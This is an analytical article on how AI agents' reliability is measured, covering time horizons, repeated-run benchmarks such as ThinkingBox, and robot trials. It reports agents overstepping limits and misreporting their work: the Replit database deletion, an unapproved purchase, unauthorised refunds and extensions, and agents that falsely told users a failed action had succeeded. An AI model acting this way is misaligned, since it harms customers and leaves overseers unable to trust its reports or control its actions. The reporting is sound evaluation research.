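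Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that tasks with constant failure rates can produce any log-logistic curve in which b is 1 or less, if the rates differ between tasks in the right way. Tasks with rising failure rates can produce the same curve, so measuring it more precisely won't show whether each task's failure rate is constant.

Repeated runs can help show whether tasks differ in difficulty or the failure rate falls during each task. In the invented example, where hard and easy tasks each have a constant failure rate, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 58% of the time on average. This equals the single-run success rate on two-hour tasks because, with a constant failure rate, doing one hour of work twice carries the same risk as doing two hours once. If all tasks were instead equally difficult and the failure rate fell during each one,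 the average single-run success rates could be exactly the same, but two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73).

Zhao's test measures how much longer a task has to be for one run to carry the same risk of failure as two runs of the original task. It has to be twice as long if the failure rate is constant during a task, more than twice if the rate falls and less than twice if it rises. On METR's data, the median for leading models was about 1.3 times on the older set of tasks and 1.4 times on the newer one. Taken at face value, this means that agents' failure rate rises as a task goes on, which is the opposite of Ord's revised view.

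The result depends on runs of the same task being independent and on the mix of hard and easy tasks being the same at every length. If a shared server problem makes runs fail together, the method will find a rising failure rate where there is none. Zhao allowed for this by comparing only runs that METR had started at different times. The result then held for all five leading models on the older set of tasks, but for only three of the five he could check on the newer set. The result also depends on the source of the human times. On the full newer set, the evidence pointed to a rising failure rate for nine of ten leading models, but it pointed to one for none of them when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on.

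Zhao's experiments cast doubt on the further assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step multiplies the last result by one listed number and adds another. The 24-step version of each problem was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48. The largest cause was the longer lists of numbers in the instructions.

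These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, and Zhao doesn't claim that agents on METR's tasks behave the same way. But the experiments show that longer tasks can be harder from the first step, and knowing only whether each run succeeded is usually not enough to tell this apart from an agent that gets worse as it works. Zhao's analysis does make it fairly clear that METR's data give no good reason to believe in falling failure rates. He found no evidence of them in any of his main analyses.

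Testers could find out more by recording at fixed points whether a run is still on track, and by building long and short versions of tasks that begin identically. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the problem as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, and its error rate returned to that of a short task. Someone who can check an agent's work halfway through may therefore do better to split a long job in two, whichever explanation is right.

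### The length at which four runs all succeed

The 80% horizon describes success in a single run of each task. A horizon can also describe repeated success, as the task length at which the chance that all k runs succeed (pass^k) falls to 50%. Zhao reports that Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría calculated this for four runs in an October 2026 preprint, using METR's data. Averaged over models, the four-run horizon was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on METR's older set of tasks and 2.39 times shorter on the newer one.

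The horizon for succeeding in all four runs would have been much shorter if tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent. For four independent runs to all succeed half the time, each needs an 84% chance of success. On a log-logistic curve with b = 1, an 84% success rate requires tasks 5.3 times shorter than the 50% horizon. At the other extreme, if the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the two horizons would be equal. The factor of 2.3 lies between these extremes, as expected from the agreement between METR's runs.

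Requiring four successes out of four made the horizon only about 2.3 times shorter on average over models, while GPT-5's 80% horizon is more than five times shorter than its 50% horizon. The two requirements differ in how they treat tasks that the agent can't do. The four-run horizon is roughly the length at which an agent passes all four runs on half the tasks, even if it fails every run on the other half. The 80% horizon allows only a fifth of all runs to fail, so an agent that can never do a quarter of the tasks of some length can't reach 80% at that length, however reliable it is on the rest.

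The four-run horizon therefore suits a job that recurs in the same form, and the 80% horizon suits a stream of unfamiliar jobs. If the ratio of 2.3 still holds for the newest models, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to a four-run horizon of about 17 hours.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

The 80% horizons that METR publishes are less reliable than its 50% horizons. The statistician Jonas Moss claimed in a LessWrong post in February 2026 that the 80% horizons "are an order of magnitude off". According to Zhao's summary of the argument, Moss's statistical model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the success rate on a typical task differs from the average success rate.

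Suppose an agent attempts three tasks of the same length, with success rates of 99%, 90% and 30%. A horizon for typical tasks would count this length as meeting an 80% requirement, because the median success rate is 90%. A horizon for average success would not, because the average is 73%. The two horizons move further apart as the tasks differ more in difficulty, and in Moss's model the gap at 80% is about a factor of ten. A manager who gives an agent many different tasks needs the average, because some will be as hard as the 30% task. Nguyen and Fithian also use the average to define the horizon that METR is trying to estimate.

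A second difficulty is that METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very long tasks affect its shape at the short end. METR acknowledges that if a new model gets better at tasks it solves only 20% of the time, its 80% horizon can go down, even if it does no worse on easier tasks. The improvement flattens the whole curve. METR would prefer a more flexible curve, but one of the original paper's main authors says that the 80% horizon was something of an afterthought and that there were too few tasks to fit a much more complex curve.

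Nguyen and Fithian tried to improve on METR's method by using data from all 26 AI models at once. As a baseline, they gave every model's curve the same steepness and let only its position vary, an approach that another METR researcher had tried. This baseline predicted held-out results better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. With a common steepness, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. So when METR's figures show one model's horizon falling by a larger fraction than another's between 50% and 80%, the difference may well be noise.

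They then improved the predictions further by dropping the assumption that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty rose steadily with task length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less progress than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an agent's success rate is close to 80% throughout the 2-to-30-minute range, a tiny change in performance can move its 80% horizon from one end of the range to the other. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls inside this range.

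The 80% horizon may be much shorter on real work than METR's chart suggests. Faisal reports an analysis by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On tasks that arose in the companies' own work, Naam put the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave roughly five hours for Google and 11 hours for OpenAI, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The choice of fitted curve can't explain the whole gap, since it changed the 80% horizon only about threefold in the table above. Most of the gap probably reflects the difference between self-contained, automatically scored tasks and the less tidy jobs that employees give an agent. OpenAI said in the same week that its models do worse on the tasks its staff assign them than on METR's original ones.

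### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

Many uses need a success rate above 80%. METR notes that some tasks aren't worth automating unless the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. But it declines to publish a 99% time horizon, and most of its reasons are sound.

The main difficulty in measuring a 99% success rate is the number of tasks required. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Simple arithmetic supports this. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so a perfect record on 300 tasks is just enough to establish a rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. If the agent fails once, establishing that rate takes about 470 tasks. METR's whole set has only 228 tasks, ranging from a few seconds of work to more than a day.

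Running fewer tasks more times each would not solve the problem. Fifty tasks with six runs each also make 300 runs, but runs of the same task usually agree, so repeating them provides little information about tasks left out of the test. METR worries that a test might omit the kind of task that the agent would fail in use.

Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks that are almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, an established benchmark, are broken.

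METR's remaining practical objection, that the tasks would need to be very short, is weaker than it used to be. For GPT-5, the curves above put the 99% horizon between a few seconds and about two minutes, and it is hard to design meaningful software tasks of that length or to time people on them. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of 35 minutes, which is an ordinary length for a task. The flattest curve in the table still gives about a minute, though, so testers would need tasks ranging from about one minute to 35 minutes.

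METR has not measured horizons at higher success rates, but expects them to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. The constant-rate model implies the same trend, since it makes every horizon a fixed fraction of the half-life. Ord used this model to estimate that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, assuming horizons double every seven months. If they doubled every 3.6 months, the delay would be just under two years.

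But the similarity of the two published trends is poor evidence for this. Both horizons come from the same two-number curve, so they are not independent measurements. A change in steepness that is barely visible at 80% can also be large at 99%. Suppose that b drifted from 1 to 0.8 over several generations of models. The 80% horizon would be 1.4 times shorter than if b had stayed the same, which is well within METR's usual margin of error of about a factor of two in each direction. The 99% horizon would be more than three times shorter, and the 99.9% horizon more than five times shorter.

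## Agents that must succeed every time

When a coding agent writes a bad patch, the project can discard it and let the agent try again. If a customer service agent refunds the wrong order, even a perfect second attempt starts with the money gone. Deleted files, cancelled bookings and messages a customer has already read cause the same problem. For work like this, a company can't get the retries that pass@k assumes, because every run in the test starts from a fresh copy of the records and the company has only one set.

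Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of handling a request correctly and keeps trying until it succeeds. On average, it fails once before each success. In a coding project, that failure uses extra computing time, but a shop may have to refund a stranger if it notices the mistake.

Rabanser and colleagues give the examples of an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

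A company can make some retries safe by letting the agent work on a copy of the records, or by holding payments and messages until a person approves them. But somebody then has to judge whether the agent's work is right, and most companies use agents to avoid having a person check every request.

In 2024, *τ-bench* introduced pass^k to measure how reliably customer service agents succeed in all k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but its rate of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and later reviewers found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks.

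### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger test of the same kind in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They ran 18 models on 507 tasks in ThinkingBox, a testing program from Microsoft, with 20 runs per task. The agents work for five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel booking company, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consultancy. The researchers modelled the tasks on confidential support cases and replaced all real records with invented ones.

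Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a traveller, played by a second language model, asks for a quiet room. The traveller gives the booking reference only if the agent asks for it. The agent must find the booking, add the preference and close the support ticket with the right resolution. An agent might tell the traveller that it has added the request when the booking doesn't show it, and the traveller would find out at check-in.

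The verifier therefore compares the whole database with the one that a correct run would leave. A missing, wrong or extra change fails the run, but the agent may take its steps in any order. On 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final reply, for example to see whether the agent warned that a quiet room isn't guaranteed.

The table gives results for seven of the models. The last column is the pass^20 that Li and colleagues published.

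| Model | Average single run | Solved at least once | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved in some runs | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Published pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 106 | 160 | 241 (47.5%) | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 45 | 334 | 128 (25.2%) | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 67 | 358 | 82 (16.2%) | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 147 | 129 | 231 (45.6%) | 46.9% |
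| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 31 | 408 | 68 (13.4%) | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 54 | 415 | 38 (7.5%) | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 77 | 386 | 44 (8.7%) | 11.8% |

Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half of the tasks 20 times in a row. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have done so on almost none of them, since 0.665^20 is about 0.03%. Instead, it almost always gets one large group of tasks right and always gets another large group wrong.

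GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Astra is much more consistent. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but its results varied from run to run on 408 of the 507 tasks, compared with 129 for Astra. Kimi-K3 would be the better choice if a company could undo failed attempts and recognise a successful one. ThinkingBox can do both because it resets the records and has the correct final state to compare against, but a working help desk usually can't do either.

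The choice between GPT-5.4 and Astra depends on whether the company can test its requests in advance. If every request goes to the agent, GPT-5.4 fails less often, in 35% of runs compared with 42% for Astra. But if the company first finds out which kinds of request an agent handles reliably and sends the rest to people, Astra can take on 231 of these tasks, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4.

### Two ways of counting the same twenty runs

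The published pass^20 figures are mostly too high because Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. This gives a task that succeeded in 19 of 20 runs 36% of full credit, and one that succeeded in 18 runs 12%. With 20 runs per task, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that passed every run. For GPT-5.2, that share is 8.7% (44 of 507 tasks), while their method gives 11.75%.

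The researchers chose the shortcut because the unbiased estimate gives a task no credit after a single failure, so weak models get nearly indistinguishable scores. That is a fair reason when comparing weak models, but the shortcut makes stronger ones look more dependable than they were. Microsoft had earlier used the strict count for GPT-5.4 and reported 25.25%. The paper reported 30.62%, although the number of tasks passed had not changed.

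The published figure for Opus 5 is exactly 241 divided by 507, so it appears to be the strict count, whereas the other models' figures use the shortcut. On the strict count, Opus 5 leads Astra by 2 points instead of 0.6. Both gaps are smaller than the margin of error, which is about plus or minus 4 points for each model.

Twenty successes in a row don't show that an agent is nearly perfect at a task. An agent with an 86% chance of success on each run would succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. A company that handles the same request thousands of times a year needs far more test runs, or some other safeguard, before it can rely on a failure rate below 1%.

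### Failed runs that look finished

A company could limit the damage from failures if it could see them. Li and colleagues checked how many of about 80,000 failed runs by 12 models appeared successful. In 81% of them, the agent had changed at least one record and then ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error message. Someone who read only the end of the conversation would have mistaken most of these failures for finished work. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent left something in the database that should not have been there.

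In one case, a car insurance customer asked for more time to pay $210. The insurer allowed customers like her two extensions a year. The agent looked up her history, saw that she had already had two, and granted a third. In another, an employee asked for wider access to an internal system. The system rejected the agent's command with an error message, but the agent told the employee that it had updated his access.

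*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval for the change. In 15 of 20 runs, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller the change was done. If the company ran the agent a second time whenever it left the booking alone, the chance of an unapproved refund would rise from 75% to 94%.

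Not every failed run is as serious as a lost payment. In one run, a customer with a missing parcel asked about the status of her support ticket, and the agent found the ticket and described it correctly. The run failed because company policy also required the agent to put the ticket on hold. This was still a real error, because the investigation into the parcel depends on the company's records.

Li and colleagues classify about 80% of failures as tool-use errors, meaning that the agent never recovered from an error message, a rejected action or a failed search. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail on purpose and found that most models coped well, but the faults they introduced included failed connections and rejected logins, which an agent can often get past by trying again. Many of the errors in ThinkingBox instead occur because the agent's plan is wrong. In the example, the employee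 already had read-only access, which the agent needed to remove before it could grant wider access. The 80% figure is also probably too high, because Li and colleagues assigned each failure to only one category and checked for tool errors first.

### Knowing when to stop

In the hotel and insurance cases, the right move was to leave the records alone. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of restraint on problems from factories and other industrial settings. For example, an agent might have to check whether a measuring instrument is precise enough for its readings to mean anything. It should analyse the readings if so, and otherwise stop or do something else. The benchmark varies the data behind each decision, so an agent can't do well by always continuing or always stopping.

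Across 13 models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. In 272 of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course, agents had reported the correct result of the check, but they still went ahead in 201 of them.

The scoring is strict, because running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent never uses the result. Experts who read a sample of the agents' reports estimated that the agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of such cases, which is still far too often for an agent working alone.

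Better instructions helped some models. When the researchers told agents that stopping could count as completing the task, the top-ranked agent's share of correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, but its share of correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% without continuing less often when it should. Twelve of the 13 models remained below 50% on decisions to stop or change course.

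Repeating the run and taking a majority vote is little protection against a mistake that an agent makes nearly every time.

### Why the true rates may be higher or lower

For ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues ran the leading models at medium effort and capped each response at 4,096 tokens, so some of the models might have done better with more room to reason. They also counted server errors and other technical faults as failures. A test of repeated success is very sensitive to such faults. If 1% of runs failed for technical reasons, an otherwise perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only about 82% of tasks.

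The simulated user sometimes made mistakes too. Two language models checked its follow-up messages and flagged an unsupported or contradictory claim in 6% of them. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they examined, so the true rate is probably lower. The checkers flagged 10% of the user's follow-up messages to GPT-5.4 and 2% of those to Opus 5. One invented detail can make a run fail, and one failed run in 20 removes a task from the last count, so the simulated user may have caused some of GPT-5.4's apparent inconsistency.

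The test was easy in other respects. The simulated users never changed their minds, pretended to misremember facts or lost their tempers. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the verifier did not check what the agent told the customer, so an agent could update the records correctly, describe the result wrongly and still pass.

### The price of a dependable task, and training for one

Li and colleagues estimated the cost of the runs at public prices from September 2026. GPT-5.6-sol was cheapest per successful run, at about 13 cents, just ahead of GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 5 cost 48 cents. The researchers then divided each model's total cost for the test by the number of tasks it solved in all 20 runs. By that measure, GPT-5.4 was cheapest at $6.80 per task. GPT-6 Astra, which ranked eighth on cost per successful run, was second at $7.45, followed by GPT-5.6-sol at $9.76 and Opus 5 at $13.30.

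These larger figures are what it costs to find one dependable task by running every task 20 times. Once a company knows which tasks are dependable, it pays for only one run of each, which cost on average about 9 cents with GPT-5.4, 17 cents with Astra and 32 cents with Opus 5. The estimates leave out the cost of fixing mistakes. A single wrong refund could easily cost more than hundreds of runs, so the failure rate usually matters more than the price of the model for this kind of work.

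Developers can also train for dependability. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. They used ThinkingBox's database check to reward the model on tasks outside the benchmark. The average score rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, while the number of tasks solved in all 20 runs nearly tripled, from 38 to 107. Kundu and Milletari report that the trained model left the booking and payments untouched in all 20 runs of the hotel task. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with ThinkingBox's tools and style of task, so the gain might be smaller in a real company. Still, the result suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from how developers train models rather than from a fixed limit on what models can do.

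### Princeton's four kinds of reliability

ThinkingBox measures whether an agent gets the same task right repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured this along with other properties that engineers expect of aircraft and nuclear reactors. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as browsing the web and working with files. The other was the 26 airline tasks in *τ-bench* that have no known errors.

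| Property | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | They repeated each task and compared the outcomes, the actions and the resources used | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | They reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still lowered many scores |
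| Predictability | They asked the agent how confident it was after each task and compared this with the result | Confidence now matches average success better, but on GAIA it is no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | A language model looked for broken rules and rated how serious they were | Newer models break fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

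The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Across models released over 24 months, it rose only slightly while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because a good average can hide a rare disaster. They calculate a separate safety score by multiplying the share of runs with a rule violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a major one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a major violation in 1%. Most companies would much prefer the first agent, especially if the major violation caused permanent harm.

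The measure of consistent outcomes, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task, has a different weakness. It gives a task a score of 1 whether the agent always solves it or always fails it. In ThinkingBox, MiniMax-M2.5 failed 504 of the 507 tasks in every run, so it would score above 0.99 and rank as the most consistent of the 18 models, ahead of Opus 5.

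The same property affects a finding about model size. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Princeton University's *Key Findings* suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be right, but a small model can also score well because it fails more tasks every time. The consistency score alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

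Five runs is also a small sample for this measure. When an agent has exactly a 50% chance on a task, five independent runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and the average score is 0.2 instead of 0. In general, the inconsistency measured over five runs is only 80% of the true value, so agents look more consistent, and more similar to each other, than they are.

### Are newer models more reliable?

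The UK's AI Security Institute reached a more encouraging conclusion than Princeton because it found that newer models succeed more often on tasks within their reach. Much of the disagreement comes from their different definitions. An invented example with 100 tasks shows how the same change can look like progress on one measure and decline on the other.

| Invented agent | Never solves | Sometimes solves | Average single run | Success on tasks within reach | Average of (2p − 1)² |
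|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60 tasks | 40 tasks, 60% of the time | 24% | 60% | 0.62 |
| Newer | 20 tasks | 80 tasks, 75% of the time | 60% | 75% | 0.40 |

The newer agent is better at everything it attempts, but its consistency score falls because it now sometimes succeeds at 40 tasks that the older agent always failed. The institute's measure ignores tasks that an agent can't do, so it shows only the improvement from 60% to 75%. Princeton's overall score also includes factors that the institute didn't measure, such as whether an agent uses similar amounts of computing each time and whether rewording the instructions makes it perform worse.

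The tasks differ too. The institute counted a run as a success if any of the agent's answers was correct, but an agent that charges the wrong amount in an airline's booking system may already have broken a rule, even if it then corrects itself.

ThinkingBox can help settle the question because it has business tasks, many runs and newer models than Princeton tested. Dividing a model's average score by the share of tasks it solved at least once gives its average success rate on those tasks. For OpenAI's models, in order of release, this rate was 55% for GPT-5.2, 72% for GPT-5.4, 71% for GPT-5.6-sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. For Moonshot's Kimi models, it rose from 45% for K2.6 to 61% for K3. These results agree with the institute's finding.

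Astra's gain is partly an effect of the definition. It solved 102 fewer tasks at least once than GPT-5.4 did, and an agent that no longer solves hard tasks occasionally will look more consistent on the rest. But Astra also solved 103 more tasks in all 20 runs, which can't result from solving fewer tasks overall. The newest models seem substantially more dependable on many business tasks, and Princeton's finding of small gains may already be out of date for them. They still fail too often, and in ways too hard to detect, for a company to let them manage its accounts unsupervised.

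### Repeated runs on coding work

Coding agents need this kind of dependability less, because reviewers can reject a bad patch before anyone uses it. But each rejection takes up their time, and some programmers now let agents work with little review.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 284 tasks that involve explaining a codebase, writing tests for it or reorganising its code. With three runs per task, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold succeeded in 43.5% of runs and solved 29.2% of tasks in all three. Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code had almost the same results. If GPT-5.4 had had the same 43.5% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 8% of them in all three runs.

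Dividing the success rate across all three runs by the rate for a single run gives the chance that, when one run succeeds, the other two do too. This chance was about 67% for GPT-5.4 and 70% for Opus 4.7, only slightly higher than for the same companies' earlier models, GPT-5.3 Codex (65%) and Opus 4.6 (66%). So on this work, unlike in ThinkingBox, the newer models improved mostly by solving more tasks rather than by solving them more consistently. Neither Opus 5 nor GPT-6 Astra was tested.

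Repeated success is hard on these tasks because an explanation of a codebase has to satisfy about ten requirements on average, and missing one fails the run. In one task, GPT-5.4 set up an email program, showed that replies could reach the wrong user and traced the cause, but it failed because it never tried a reply that matched no user. A language model judges whether each requirement is met, so some of the variation between runs may come from the judge.

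The choice of scaffold affected average scores more than reliability. GPT-5.4 scored 5.5 points higher on single runs in Codex than in a minimal scaffold, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by only 0.3 points. The difference could be due to chance, but a developer who looked only at the average would have seen a clear improvement.

The same models are already consistent on short programming exercises. Li and colleagues ran an extended version of HumanEval inside ThinkingBox with five runs per problem, and GPT-5.4 solved 97% of the problems at least once and 88% every time. On single runs, the older reasoning model o3-pro trailed it by only 3 points, compared with 46 on the business tasks. A high and stable score on short, self-contained problems is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a long conversation with a customer's records at stake. Repeated success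 is generally harder on longer tasks, but the effect seems much stronger in software engineering than in document processing, so a company has to measure it on its own kind of work.

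## Robots: time limits, retries and human help

After a failed robot run, somebody has to put objects such as a dropped mug back in the right place and check that the gripper still works, whereas software testers can restore a database in seconds and start every run from an identical copy. Each robot run, which researchers call a trial, takes staff time, so they usually do few of them. Staff also stand close enough to help, and a success rate alone doesn't show whether they did.

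Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Developers train these models largely on demonstrations, in which a person moves the robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the images and movements.

### What a success rate can leave out

Suppose a company announces that its robot clears a dinner table with a 90% success rate. The robot may have had one minute or ten. It may have picked up each cup on the first try or dropped one four times. An employee may have pushed a plate back within reach, or a remote operator may have taken over for the wine glasses. The 90% might reflect partial credit, with the robot clearing nine items out of ten on average and never finishing a table.

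A video can hide how long a robot took, how often it failed and whether a person was controlling it. At ten times normal speed, a ten-minute job takes one minute. The company can also film repeatedly and publish the best take. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten takes, so publishing the best of ten is equivalent to reporting pass@10. Remote control is hard to spot on film, and a video of a remotely controlled robot shows only what the hardware can do.

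*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real robots in Singapore, Malaysia and China. It reports the share of trials that complete the whole task separately from progress, which is the average share of the task's requirements that the robot meets. On a drawer task, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 averaged 68% progress but succeeded in only one of 25 trials. On a walking humanoid robot, no model completed any of the five tasks, but average progress ranged from 13% to 23%.

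Progress scores are still useful to developers, even when a model fails too often to satisfy a customer. In a test of closing a laptop, the model MolmoAct2 brought the lid almost all the way down in 24 of 25 trials but closed it fully in only seven. Another model, G0.5, began to lower the lid in every trial but got it halfway down only once. The first model needs to learn the final push, while the second still needs to learn most of the movement.

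### Time limits and throughput

A time limit can lower a robot's measured success rate. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's TRI LBM Team (2025) tested robot arms on real tables and in a simulation. The arms turned a mug the right way up more often in the real tests, although the team had expected the simulation to be easier. The simulation stopped every trial at a fixed time, whereas a person decided when to give up on a real trial. When the team recounted the real trials, accepting only successes that came before the simulation's limit, the success rate fell to a level similar to the simulation's.

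*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a two-armed robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. A double espresso counts as a success only if the robot completes every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. To succeed at box assembly, it must build a box from a flat sheet and stack it in under 600 seconds. Most box-assembly failures came from running out of time, so a longer limit would probably have raised the success rate without any improvement in the robot.

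The company therefore also reports throughput, the number of tasks the robot completes per hour. Throughput is the success rate times the number of attempts per hour, so slow attempts lower it even when they succeed. On T-shirts and shorts, the first round of training from the robot's own experience raised the success rate above 90%. The second round mainly made the robot faster, and throughput rose by 50% over the two rounds.

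On espresso and a harder laundry task, this kind of training more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. The espresso robot's final success rate was above 90%, so it probably started around 80%. Going from 80% to 90% at the same speed would raise throughput by only an eighth, so most of the gain came from working faster.

These are the company's own measurements, and human raters judged whether each trial succeeded. Amin and colleagues also report that the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Long runs are good evidence that a robot seldom gets badly stuck, but they don't show how many attempts failed. A robot that started an espresso every 200 seconds for 13 hours and succeeded 90% of the time would fail on about 23 of its 234 attempts.

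Training took a lot of human help. People reset the scene between trials and labelled the results. In each round of training on boxes, an expert took over by remote control at some point in 360 of the 960 trials. A company that wants the same performance on a new task has to allow for this work, although the help doesn't undermine the final success rates.

### How long a robot can work alone

The average time between human interventions is the robot's working time divided by the number of times a person had to step in. Two robots with the same success rate can differ greatly on this measure and on throughput, as an invented example shows.

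| Invented box-packing robot | Success rate | Time per attempt | Boxes finished per hour | Failures that need a person | Working time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast robot | 90% | 2 minutes | 27 | All | 20 minutes |
| Slow robot | 90% | 6 minutes | 9 | 1 in 10 | 10 hours |

The fast robot jams whenever it fails, while the slow one usually pushes the spoiled box aside and starts another. If a person takes five minutes to clear each jam, the fast robot stands idle for a fifth of the time and its output falls to about 22 boxes an hour. That is still more than twice the slow robot's output, but somebody has to stay nearby all day, whereas the slow robot can work through the night alone.

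An intervention rate can mislead too. Counting only the times staff touch the robot misses every case of remote control. A robot that can't detect a crooked box won't signal for help, so it may run for a long time between interventions while producing boxes that nobody can use. Buyers also need the finished work inspected.

### What a perfect record proves

Small numbers of trials make high success rates very hard to establish. Like the software agents described earlier, a robot with a true success rate of 86% would succeed in 20 independent trials in a row about 5% of the time. Twenty successes out of twenty are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 86%. (This is a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval would start at 83%.)

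After n trials without a failure, the lower limit is 0.05^(1/n), or about 1 − 3/n when n is large. A single failure lowers it noticeably.

| Number of trials | Lowest compatible rate with no failures | Lowest compatible rate with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 25 | 89% | 82% |
| 50 | 94% | 91% |
| 300 | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Showing a success rate of 99.9% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one. At 200 seconds per trial, 3,000 trials would take a week of continuous work, even if resetting the scene took no time. Toyota's whole study, which is large for robotics, included 1,800 real-world trials.

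*RoboColosseum* gives each model 25 trials per task and reports perfect scores as 100% ± 0. The usual formula for standard error gives zero whenever every trial has the same result. It would be more informative to report that the true rate could be as low as 89%. Operators stopped one model on the drawer task after a single trial because it was unsafe, and Nguyen and colleagues scored the remaining 24 trials as failures. That is a sensible way to rank a dangerous robot, but the resulting 0% ± 0 is based on one observation.

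Scoring mistakes also limit how high a success rate robot trials can verify. Toyota had a second group of people check about 27% of its real-world trials, and they found discrepancies over success in 2.3% of those they checked. Errors at that rate make little difference when a robot succeeds about half the time, but they would make a claim of 99.9% success impossible to verify, because scoring mistakes would outnumber the robot's failures.

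### Telling two robots apart

Comparing two robots takes more trials than testing one. If two robots each succeed half the time and get 50 trials each, their scores will differ by 10 percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance. A difference must reach about 20 points to be statistically significant. Reliably detecting a real improvement from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 trials of each robot.

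Toyota's researchers tried to limit other sources of error. They ran 50 real trials for each combination of task, model and conditions, in random order, and the people running the trials didn't know which model was controlling the robot. These operators set up the objects by matching the live camera image to a picture of the required starting position.

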